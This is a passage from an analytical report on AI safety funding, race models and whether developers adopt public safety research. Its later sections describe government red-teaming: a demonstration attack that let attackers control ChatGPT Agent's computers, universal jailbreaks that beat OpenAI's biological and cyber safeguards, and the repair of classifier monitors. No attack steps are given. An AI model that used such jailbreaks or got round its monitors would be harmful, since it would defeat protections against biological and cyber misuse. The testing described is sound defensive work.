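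The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) gives an estimate of just over $100 million for global spending on AI safety in 2024, and claims that spending is more than a thousand times too low. The figure is probably incomplete, because it would cover only 100 safety researchers worldwide if each cost a company $1 million a year in pay and computing power. It must also rest on a narrower definition of safety than the Federation's, since the National Science Foundation's grants alone could have come to about that much.

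Still, the estimate makes public money look much more important. UK AISI's regular budget is nearly as large as this figure for the whole world in 2024. Even if the true amount were ten times higher, at $1 billion, UK AISI's $88 million would equal about 9% of it, compared with about 0.01% of the four firms' capital spending. Not all of the institute's money goes on research, but a funder of this size can noticeably affect which safety problems people study.

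### What more money would buy

Computing power is one clear limit on public research. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and university teams often cannot afford to test this. They publish promising results and leave the expensive tests to developers, who may have other priorities. The Alignment Project tries to reduce this problem by offering researchers access to computing power as well as grants. More funding for large-scale tests could therefore increase uptake even if it produced no new ideas, because developers would have better evidence that a method works on systems like their own.

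Salaries are another limit. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down industry pay to work there, but an institute cannot count on finding enough people who will. CAISI's problem is more severe, because $10 million would pay for 25 specialists if each cost $400,000 a year, including computing power and overheads.

The Institute for Progress argues that the US government needs an expert team to track AI progress and international competition. Policymakers' questions include when open-weight models become an unacceptable biosecurity risk, how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, and whether foreign models contain hidden backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure. A small team that spends its time on Chinese competition has less time to develop safeguards that American companies could use. Fist and colleagues, from the same think tank, list the government's ability to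 understand and respond to automated AI research as one of seven areas for action.

Other proposals would spend far more than CAISI receives, without giving the money to CAISI. The New Lines Institute (2026) wants the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. That is $300 million a year, 30 times CAISI's annual budget. CAISI would set up working groups to inform the investment, focusing on how to measure the systems' safety. The institute proposes this because it believes the most versatile forms of machine learning are not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses.

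That research could be valuable in hospitals or power stations, where a buyer may prefer a narrower system that fails less often. Its influence on frontier developers is harder to predict. A company that has spent billions on one kind of model can add a new test or filter fairly easily, but would need a much stronger reason to change the model's design. The size of a research programme therefore matters less than whether its results fit the systems developers already build.

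Access to the newest models depends only partly on money. A researcher can pay to use a released model like any other customer, but testing a model before release, or with its safeguards off, requires the developer's permission. A larger budget would not have prevented UK AISI's loss of access in September 2026.

### When companies pay for public research

Companies can supply some of the money, computing power and access that public institutes lack. They also have a stake in the findings.

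The Alignment Project is the clearest example of a public research fund that AI companies help pay for. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, enough for about twelve projects of average size. This was about a fifth of the £27 million that the UK government announced in February 2026. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back the fund, as do charities, investors and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The announcement doesn't list these backers' individual contributions, so the companies' combined share may be well above a fifth.

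A company that pays for research could influence which questions researchers ask. Researchers hoping for another grant might avoid a project that would embarrass a backer, even if nobody told them to. The Alignment Project has some protection against this. UK AISI runs it, no single company supplies most of the money, and most advisory board members are academics, although one works at Google DeepMind. The government's announcement does not set out any rule on whether backers can see results early or object to publication. Such a rule would make the researchers' independence easier to judge.

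Company funding does more damage to the credibility of safety evaluations than to that of published methods. If an academic with an OpenAI grant proposes a new training method, other researchers can try it and see whether it works. But they may be unable to repeat an OpenAI-funded test that finds OpenAI's model safe, because they don't have the same access as the tester.

Co-funding may make uptake more likely. OpenAI described its support for the project as complementing its internal alignment work. Its staff have a reason to follow the results, and they may know early which methods would suit their models. But public money could still subsidise work that the company would have done anyway.

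The AI Biosecurity Lab depends more heavily on companies. Reid reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, on top of the government's £100 million. The lab will also partner with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a life sciences company.

Credits are less useful than cash because the lab can spend them only on the donor's products, at prices the donor sets. Providing £200 million of credits may also cost the companies much less than £200 million, since they normally charge more for using a model than it costs to run. Over time, the lab may build its software and procedures around the donors' models, which would make switching expensive.

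The lab's announced purpose is to detect and monitor biological threats. It therefore has less reason to favour the companies than if its main task were to grade their models, which would create a serious conflict of interest. A conflict could still arise if the lab found that a criminal had used one of the donors' models to design a pathogen, because it would have to report a failure by a company on which its daily work depended. Having two suppliers helps, because the lab could continue with one if it fell out with the other.

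Reid says Britain's wider aim is to act as an "honest broker" on AI, which requires other countries and companies to believe that its institutes are independent. Some of the people involved know both sides well. Matt Clifford, for example, who welcomed the lab on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. This gives the government a reason to publish the terms on which it accepts the credits, although it is not evidence of improper influence.

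The Straits Times describes the extra £120 million for UK AISI as government investment, with no contribution from companies. The institute will therefore depend less on money from the companies whose models it tests, though it will still need their permission to test them.

### Whether a much larger programme would be worth its cost

In *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), RAND, an American research organisation, considers a national programme costing $10 billion, a thousand times CAISI's annual budget. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), RAND uses break-even analysis to assess whether such an investment could make sense under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and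 costs.

Break-even analysis starts with the cost of a programme and works out how much good the programme would have to do to cover it. Readers can then judge whether that much is plausible. This is useful when nobody can predict the benefit with confidence, because a normal cost-benefit study depends on such a prediction. RAND applied similar reasoning in an October 2025 report on what must be true for the benefits of different ways of preventing, reducing and responding to AI risks to justify their costs.

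A simple formula shows why uptake matters to this kind of calculation. The formula and the numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from RAND. Let *C* be the cost of the research, *L* the loss from an AI disaster, and *p* the probability of that disaster if the research does not take place. Let *e* be the share of the risk that a new safeguard removes where developers install it, and *u* the share of the risk that comes from systems whose developers do so. The programme breaks even when

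*u* × *e* × *p* × *L* = *C*.

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 billion, so a $10 billion programme has to remove a tenth of the risk to break even. If every developer installs the safeguard, it needs to be only 10% effective. If the developers that use it account for a quarter of the risk, it has to be 40% effective. If they account for less than a tenth, the programme cannot break even, even with a perfect safeguard.

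The real requirement is stricter for two reasons. First, *u* should include only developers that would not have found a similar safeguard on their own. Second, the most careful companies are likely to install the safeguard first, and they may account for little of the risk. If most of the danger comes from one reckless developer, use by all the others barely reduces it.

Larger estimates of the danger change the result a great deal. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on preventing a death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. If the risk falls within the next twenty years, spreading the sum over that time gives about 5% of GDP a year. Jones adds that the right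 amount depends on how effective the spending is.

Jones's full model gives more cautious estimates. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. Jones wrote the paper before starting his current leave from Stanford University to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*. He presented it at a conference whose organisers chose to publish papers without waiting for journal review, DT Next reports.

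The forum post about underfunding uses Jones's work to argue that the US should spend between 3,000 and 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024, or roughly 1% to 5% of American GDP. These multiples are only as reliable as the estimate that the world spent $100 million that year.

Jones's numbers also make RAND's question seem easy to answer. At $100,000 per person, eliminating a 1% risk of death for about 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. A $10 billion programme would therefore be worth its cost if it removed just 0.03% of that risk, lowering each person's chance of death from 1% to 0.9997%. Almost any programme could meet that threshold on paper. The calculation gives a strong reason to spend more on reducing the risk, but it does little to show whether research grants are the way to do it.

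Platypus Economics introduces Jones's reasoning with the example of airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car and make death in a crash less likely. A federal law from the 1990s requires them in every new car in America. An economist estimating the value of airbags can therefore assume that carmakers will install them, but someone estimating the value of a public safety method for AI also has to estimate how many developers will choose to use it, which depends partly on its cost to them.

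## Whether cheaper safety methods lead developers to use them

A developer that is free to choose will adopt a safeguard when its own gain exceeds its own cost. Benefits to others affect that choice only through laws, contracts or the conscience of the people deciding. Making a safeguard cheaper therefore leads a developer to adopt it only if the cost falls below what the safeguard is worth to that developer.

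### When a safeguard pays for itself

In an invented example, a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year. Each year it saves the developer $20 million in repairs and lost customers and prevents $200 million in harm to other people. The total benefit is more than four times the cost, but the developer would lose $30 million a year by installing the safeguard.

| Situation | Developer's yearly cost | Developer's yearly gain | Does it adopt? |
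|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $50 million | $20 million | No |
| Research cuts the cost to $30 million | $30 million | $20 million | No |
| Research cuts the cost to $15 million | $15 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Original price, but the developer must bear $40 million of others' losses | $50 million | $60 million | Yes |

Cutting the price of the safety method by $20 million does not lead the developer to adopt it, but cutting it by another $15 million does. Society is then $205 million a year better off, including $5 million for the developer.

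The smaller cut could still be useful in combination with a law. At the original price, the developer adopts the safeguard only if the law makes it bear more than $30 million of other people's losses. Cutting the price to $30 million lowers that threshold to $10 million, so research that has no effect by itself can allow a milder rule to work. A developer that sells mainly to banks might save $35 million a year from the same safeguard and install it at the $30 million price even without a law.

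How much a developer gains from making a model safer depends on who suffers when the model fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies lose customers' trust when the chatbot gives bad advice, so they will pay for a safer one, either by training it further on their own data or through the fees they pay the developer. The market therefore supplies some safety without regulation. But the developer bargains with each agency separately and keeps only part of the value its safety work creates, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

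Lower costs have a gradual effect in Tsoy's model, because firms choose how much safety training to do instead of making a single yes-or-no decision. When the agencies do some of the training themselves, the total amount of safety data is

*N* = (*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

Here *λ* is the cost of each piece of data, *β* is how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulate, *b* is how much the remaining accidents cost, and *A* is how strongly a firm's profit responds to its costs. If *β* is 1, halving the cost of data increases the amount of data by about 41%. However, when data become cheaper for the agencies, the developer may do less safety training of its own and leave more of it to the agencies, although the chatbots still become safer.

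Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which limits how far the result applies to frontier developers. A travel agency can pay for better advice because it has a contract with the developer, but the victims of a biological attack have no contract through which they could pay for greater safety.

Competition can add to a safeguard's cost by making delay expensive. If the $15 million safeguard also holds up a release by a month, and the developer loses $10 million in sales to a rival during that time, the total cost is $25 million. That is more than the $20 million the safeguard is worth to the developer, so the developer leaves it out. If the rival also waits a month, fewer customers switch and the lost sales might be only $2 million. Adopting the safeguard then costs $17 million and leaves the developer $3 million better off. But if releasing immediately while the rival waits would bring in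 more than $3 million from the rival's customers, the developer does better by skipping the safeguard.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait too long so they can learn from a rival's experience.

### How a race changes the choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the basic model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

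A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. Teams do not care who wins when *e* = 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

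*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

In this model, teams give up speed, not money, for safety, and each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Public research could reduce that loss, although Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case. If each unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit, the same steps would give *s* = 2*μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend steering research towards kinds of AI for which skipping precautions brings little advantage.

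They also found that information can be dangerous. With two teams, and *μ* and *e* still at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. This is awkward for public testing institutes, because their published results help show who is ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, conclude instead that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to each other. If firms can hide their progress for a while, one can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use information to restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic on this point because real developers release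 models repeatedly and watch each other closely.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm usually shifts resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. With enough firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

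The same model suggests that a firm can slow its rivals by committing convincingly to caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large this effect might be. With three developers each putting half of their computing power into making models more capable, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one almost stops this work, the other two reduce their share only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a rule made all three cut back as much as that one, it would fall to 6%.

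Gan's percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to put half their computing power into capability research. The difference between 57% and 6% still illustrates why one careful developer may achieve little. Its caution means that its rivals lose less by delaying, but they can still gain by moving faster.

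### Why the most careful developer may not be the best one to subsidise

Governments can also lower the cost of safety by subsidising what developers need to produce it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies subsidies for computing power, or compute. A firm can use the same chips to make its model safer or more capable, so a government that subsidises compute cannot be sure the money will go towards safety.

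Each firm in the model decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it. Let *P* be the compute it spends on performance and *S* the compute it spends on safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are then

*p* = *B* × *P*ᵝ

*s* = *A* × *S*ᵅ × *p*⁻ᶿ.

*B* and *A* measure how good the firm is at producing performance and safety, respectively. The exponents *β* and *α* measure how quickly each improves with more compute. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable, so a high *θ* means a heavy safety tax. If *θ* is negative, better performance makes the system safer.

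A firm's chance of winning the market equals its share of the firms' combined performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each firm suffers a loss *d*. All firms pay for their compute whatever happens. The odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster are *s*, so *s* = 1 means a 50% chance and *s* = 3 means 75%. Any firm can cause a disaster in the main version of the model, while only the winner can in another version.

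Jensen and colleagues first consider identical firms, for which a subsidy makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a firm uses cheap compute to quadruple its spending on both safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by 4 to the power *α* − *θβ*. If its chance of avoiding a disaster was 50%, it rises to about 59% when *θ* is 0.5, but falls to about 41% when *θ* is 1.5 because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes.

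Unlike cheap compute, public research can raise *A* or *α*, or lower *θ*, without giving firms more resources for performance. It can also change how cheap compute affects safety. If a new method brought *θ* below *α*/*β*, falling chip prices would start to make systems safer instead of more dangerous.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one firm always reduces the danger. The firm gets so far ahead that its rivals can no longer compete, and it can then spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger, because the firm is still in a close race and spends much of the subsidy on performance. The result for large subsidies assumes a fixed prize. A company that keeps gaining from better performance after its rivals have dropped out would have less reason to turn to safety.

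Who should receive a moderate subsidy depends on *θ*. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that halves one firm's compute price when one of the two firms is better at producing performance. If *θ* is low, subsidising the weaker firm is usually better in the main version of their model, because a wider gap would push that firm to cut corners on safety. If *θ* is fairly high, subsidising the stronger firm is better because it relieves some of the pressure on the likely winner. At still higher values, subsidising neither firm is safest.

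Jensen and colleagues find that whether a government should help the most careful developer depends on what makes that developer careful. Suppose one firm is more careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, while its rival thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two firms disagree strongly enough, helping the careful firm is better. If they disagree only slightly, helping it often reduces safety.

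If one firm is more careful because it expects a disaster to harm it more, it is often better to subsidise the other firm. The careful firm keeps most of its precautions when it falls behind, but the less worried firm cuts its own sharply, and giving it a lead reduces the temptation to do so. A government that awarded computing credits for a good safety record could therefore increase the total danger. The credits would also give firms a reason to build a good record, but the model does not include this effect.

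Jensen and colleagues could not prove these results in general, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and checked that each pattern held. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of extra resources also depends on the situation. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms.

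### When safer systems lead people to take more risks

Developers who adopt a safeguard may then take more risk elsewhere, which economists call offsetting behaviour or risk compensation. Suppose people use a model 100 million times a month and two uses in every million cause harm, resulting in 200 harmful incidents. A new safeguard halves the rate, so the developer feels able to offer the model to more customers, and use triples to 300 million. The model then causes 300 incidents a month, 50% more than before.

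Total harm would have stayed the same if use had doubled. The extra use also has benefits, so an increase in total harm does not by itself prove that the safeguard was a mistake. But the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

Developers can also use a safety improvement to build riskier systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this problem. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which a breakthrough makes many systems safer with little loss of performance. Every company learns about it, but a few years later their systems are as risky as before because each company has used the extra safety to increase performance and keep up with its rivals.

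A company can turn a safety improvement into more performance only if it still has room to improve performance by accepting more risk. A moderately careful company has that room because it has been holding back. A reckless company may already have pushed performance so far that any further gain would be too expensive, in which case the safety improvement reduces risk instead. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good at the companies that care least about safety, if those companies adopt them.

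In some versions of Trager's model, a safety improvement can raise total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. In Gan's model, developers undo only part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers did not change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, the chance falls only to 66%. For larger gains in productivity, they undo up to about a third of the benefit.

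Making safety research less productive does not slow the race in Gan's model either. Developers have a reason to slow down only if they learn something useful about safety in the extra time. When Gan reduced the productivity of safety research by a quarter, the developers moved as fast as the model allowed.

Fudenberg and Koh find that public safety research can encourage restraint. In their model, a safe limit on capability rises at a steady rate as safety research advances, and danger begins when the leading firm exceeds it. Faster safety research lets firms that stay within the limit develop more quickly, which makes restraint more profitable. But if firms expect exceeding the limit to carry little risk of disaster, they may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they do.

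### Which kinds of research developers are likely to use

Developers are most likely to use methods that improve the product. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks and pleases customers, so a developer would probably pay almost any reasonable price for it. Public funding adds least for such methods, since the developer would probably have paid for the research anyway.

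Public research can add more when a method is expensive to invent but cheap to use. In the example at the start, suppose it takes $100 million of research to cut the safeguard's price from $50 million to $15 million a year. The developer would then gain $5 million a year from installing it, so it would use the safeguard but would not pay for the research, which would take 20 years to recoup. Society would gain $205 million a year and recoup the research cost in less than six months. A cheap filter for dangerous requests might fit this description, provided it rarely blocks harmless ones.

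Developers are less likely to adopt safety methods that delay a release. Even if the testing software is free and takes little staff time, an extra month of testing may cost a developer a great deal in lost sales. Researchers can help by making the test faster, for example by replacing a month of expert work with an automated check that takes two days. If the test has to remain slow, a developer is much more likely to use it when its rivals do too.

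Some research produces no safety method, only evidence that a model is too dangerous to release. Making this research cheaper would not make developers more willing to accept its findings, because accepting them means giving up some or all of the revenue from the model. The evidence can still influence a developer if it shows that the developer itself would suffer from the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when their risk of disaster is low and restrain themselves when it is high, so convincing evidence of a higher risk could change their behaviour.

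Reckless developers may carry on regardless, as *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* predicts. The paper says that cautious developers have the same financial interests, but that their leaders' values partly protect them. Research of this kind would then have the least influence on reckless developers, who most need it.

Whether a company accepts a safety measure depends on more than the usefulness lost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats that loss as an important predictor of political feasibility, but possibly not the main one. A company may reject a measure that sacrifices little usefulness because no team wants to be responsible for it, or adopt one that sacrifices more because a senior manager insists on it.

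### How well the models fit real developers

The race models leave out several pressures that could make developers more careful. The developers in Gan's model earn nothing from ordinary customers during the race, so they can't lose business after an embarrassing failure. None of the models accounts for staff who might leave over a neglected danger. Liability and insurance can make a developer pay for harm to others, as in the last row of the table above. An accident can quickly change what managers believe about the risks, but most of the models assume that firms know the risks from the start. All these pressures are weaker for dangers that customers cannot see, so whether developers adopt safeguards against those dangers depends more on the safeguards' price and on the values of the people in charge.

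In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more right away. Each unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

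The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Their rival's previous choice was a better predictor. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen safely, the odds that they would choose unsafely in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just done so.

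Players also tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind, but this result was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The game supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but because it did not vary the cost of choosing safely, it does not test whether cheaper safety would make them more careful.

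The most important numbers in the models are still unknown. Jensen and colleagues cite many studies showing that performance improves predictably with more compute, but found much less evidence about safety. They do not estimate *θ*, which largely determines whether a subsidy helps. Benchmark results from Ren and colleagues suggest that *θ* is low or negative for truthfulness, which improved with capability, but positive for biosecurity, which worsened as capability increased. So there may be no single safety tax, and a subsidy that reduces one danger could increase another.

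Developers could supply better data on the effects of safeguards. When a company adds one, it can record the extra computing cost, the days of delay, the change in performance and the number of harmless requests blocked. If companies shared these records with public researchers, a funder could see which methods have benefits to developers that nearly outweigh their drawbacks, and concentrate on reducing those drawbacks.

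## What developers have taken up from public research

The evidence of uptake is clearest where government testers found a fault in an AI system and the developer repaired it. UK AISI and CAISI have both found faults that OpenAI and Anthropic then repaired, which shows the third level of influence, a changed system. The evidence is weaker for three other products of public research: the Inspect testing software, the safety case, and filtering dangerous material out of training data.

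### Faults that government testers found

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. Later evidence comes from OpenAI's system cards, which report tests of its new models.

| Test | Developer's response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day | OpenAI reports nothing outstanding |
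| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, from May 2025 | OpenAI made several kinds of repair after more than a dozen reports | Experts could still get through, with difficulty |
| Both institutes on Anthropic's misuse filters, up to September 2025 | Anthropic patched some flaws and redesigned its safeguards after one finding | Anthropic was still working on at least one successful attack |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, April 2026 | OpenAI made several updates | UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked |

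OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and a computer on someone's behalf. According to the paper, the flaws could in certain circumstances have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time.

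A repair that takes one business day probably costs little, and leaving the flaws in place would have exposed OpenAI's customers. A developer has good commercial reasons to make such a repair even if no law requires it.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse took longer. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. In response to the tests, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content.

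OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the whole system substantially stronger by the end. The institute could still find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, but doing so now took sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings. OpenAI would therefore probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to misuse its models. Most of the repairs fixed particular weaknesses, but after one discovery Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address a whole class of attacks. This is the strongest evidence of influence in either company's account, because a redesign takes more work than a patch and can stop attacks that nobody has tried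 yet. Anthropic does not say how much the redesign cost or how long it took.

The most recent of the four tests had a less satisfactory result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, and that it succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version it received was misconfigured. Other outside teams had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI says the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that the company had verified from their work. This is some evidence that the safeguards improved, but it does not show whether UK AISI's jailbreak would still have worked.

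### How much safer the systems became

In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one as in the other. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

The 40-fold figure measures the effort an expert needs, so it doesn't mean the model became 40 times safer. An attacker with enough time could still succeed, and one who found a working method could share it with people without expertise. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The improvement was also limited to certain models and kinds of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that protection still varies across companies.

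The figure also does not show how much of the improvement came from UK AISI. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, and OpenAI worked with several other outside testers. Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. Some of these people might have found the same faults.

Anthropic's account gives a reason to think ordinary testers would not have found all the weaknesses that the institutes did. The company says public bounty programmes produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. Anthropic also let the institutes see the scores its classifiers gave their attempts, which ordinary testers could not see, so the institutes could tell when they were getting closer to success.

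OpenAI points out that some of the failures UK AISI found with this privileged access would have been much harder for a malicious user to find, because a real attacker could not see the monitors' reasoning and would risk losing their account. Fixing such a flaw does change the system, but it may prevent less harm than fixing one that any determined user could find.

### When a test measures danger instead of finding a fault

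Both institutes also measure what new models can do, but these results are less closely linked to changes in systems. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on its narrow cyber tasks, although the lead was within the margin of error. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. CAISI found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 trained to answer every request.

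OpenAI published these findings in the system card. It classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, below its top category of "Critical", and added safeguards. But it had already given two earlier models the same classification, and its own tests also supported that classification for GPT-5.5. Publishing the institutes' results is declared use, though nothing in the card indicates that OpenAI would have classified or released the model differently without them.

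OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the attack on the same simulated network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. The earlier card had reported one success in ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference between one and two could easily be chance, but the rise to seven is hard to dismiss as chance.

Timing can also rule out some kinds of influence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it would not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The published findings came too late to have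 caused Anthropic's original decision, although the institute may have told the company something in private beforehand.

### A safeguard built with a government agency

Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier to detect signs of nuclear misuse in conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company has deployed the classifier on Claude, its family of models, and that early data suggest it works well on real conversations.

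This also reaches the third level, based on the developer's own evidence. It has a stronger claim to the fourth level than most repairs, because governments keep much of what they know about nuclear weapons secret. Working alone, Anthropic would probably still have built a nuclear filter, but a worse one, because it could not easily have hired people who were free to tell it which questions are dangerous.

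Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the agency. If a company that had no such filter installed one after seeing Anthropic's approach, that would be better evidence of influence than another statement from Anthropic.

### Inspect and the people who use it

Use of UK AISI's Inspect toolkit is easier to trace than use of a research finding, because code built on the toolkit contains references to it. Most of its known users are outside evaluators. The institute has also released an extension, Inspect Cyber, for testing AI agents that carry out cyberattacks.

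In October 2025 the frontier developer Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that runs on Inspect. Petri has one AI model hold conversations with another to look for bad behaviour. The public collection of Inspect tests includes some that Google DeepMind designed, though this does not show whether DeepMind uses Inspect internally.

For Anthropic, this evidence goes a little beyond declared use, because anyone can read Petri's code. It shows uptake in how the company tests models, but not that any model changed as a result. If Petri revealed a fault and Anthropic then retrained the model, Inspect would have contributed to the repair indirectly, as a tool that helped find the fault.

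Without Inspect, Anthropic would probably have built Petri on something else. OpenAI had released its own free evaluation software in 2023, and the research group EleutherAI maintained another widely used toolkit. Inspect mainly adds convenience and a common format. If an outside evaluator and a developer both use it, the developer can run the evaluator's test and see whether it gets the same result. This removes a common excuse for ignoring an unwelcome finding, that the tester set up the model badly.

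Apollo Research tested Inspect against its own framework. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in Inspect's record, because Apollo knew what it would have used otherwise. But Apollo is an evaluator, and without Inspect it would have kept testing models with its old software. A similar trial inside a frontier developer could measure how many staff hours Inspect saved and whether the developer used them to run more tests.

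### Where the idea of a safety case came from

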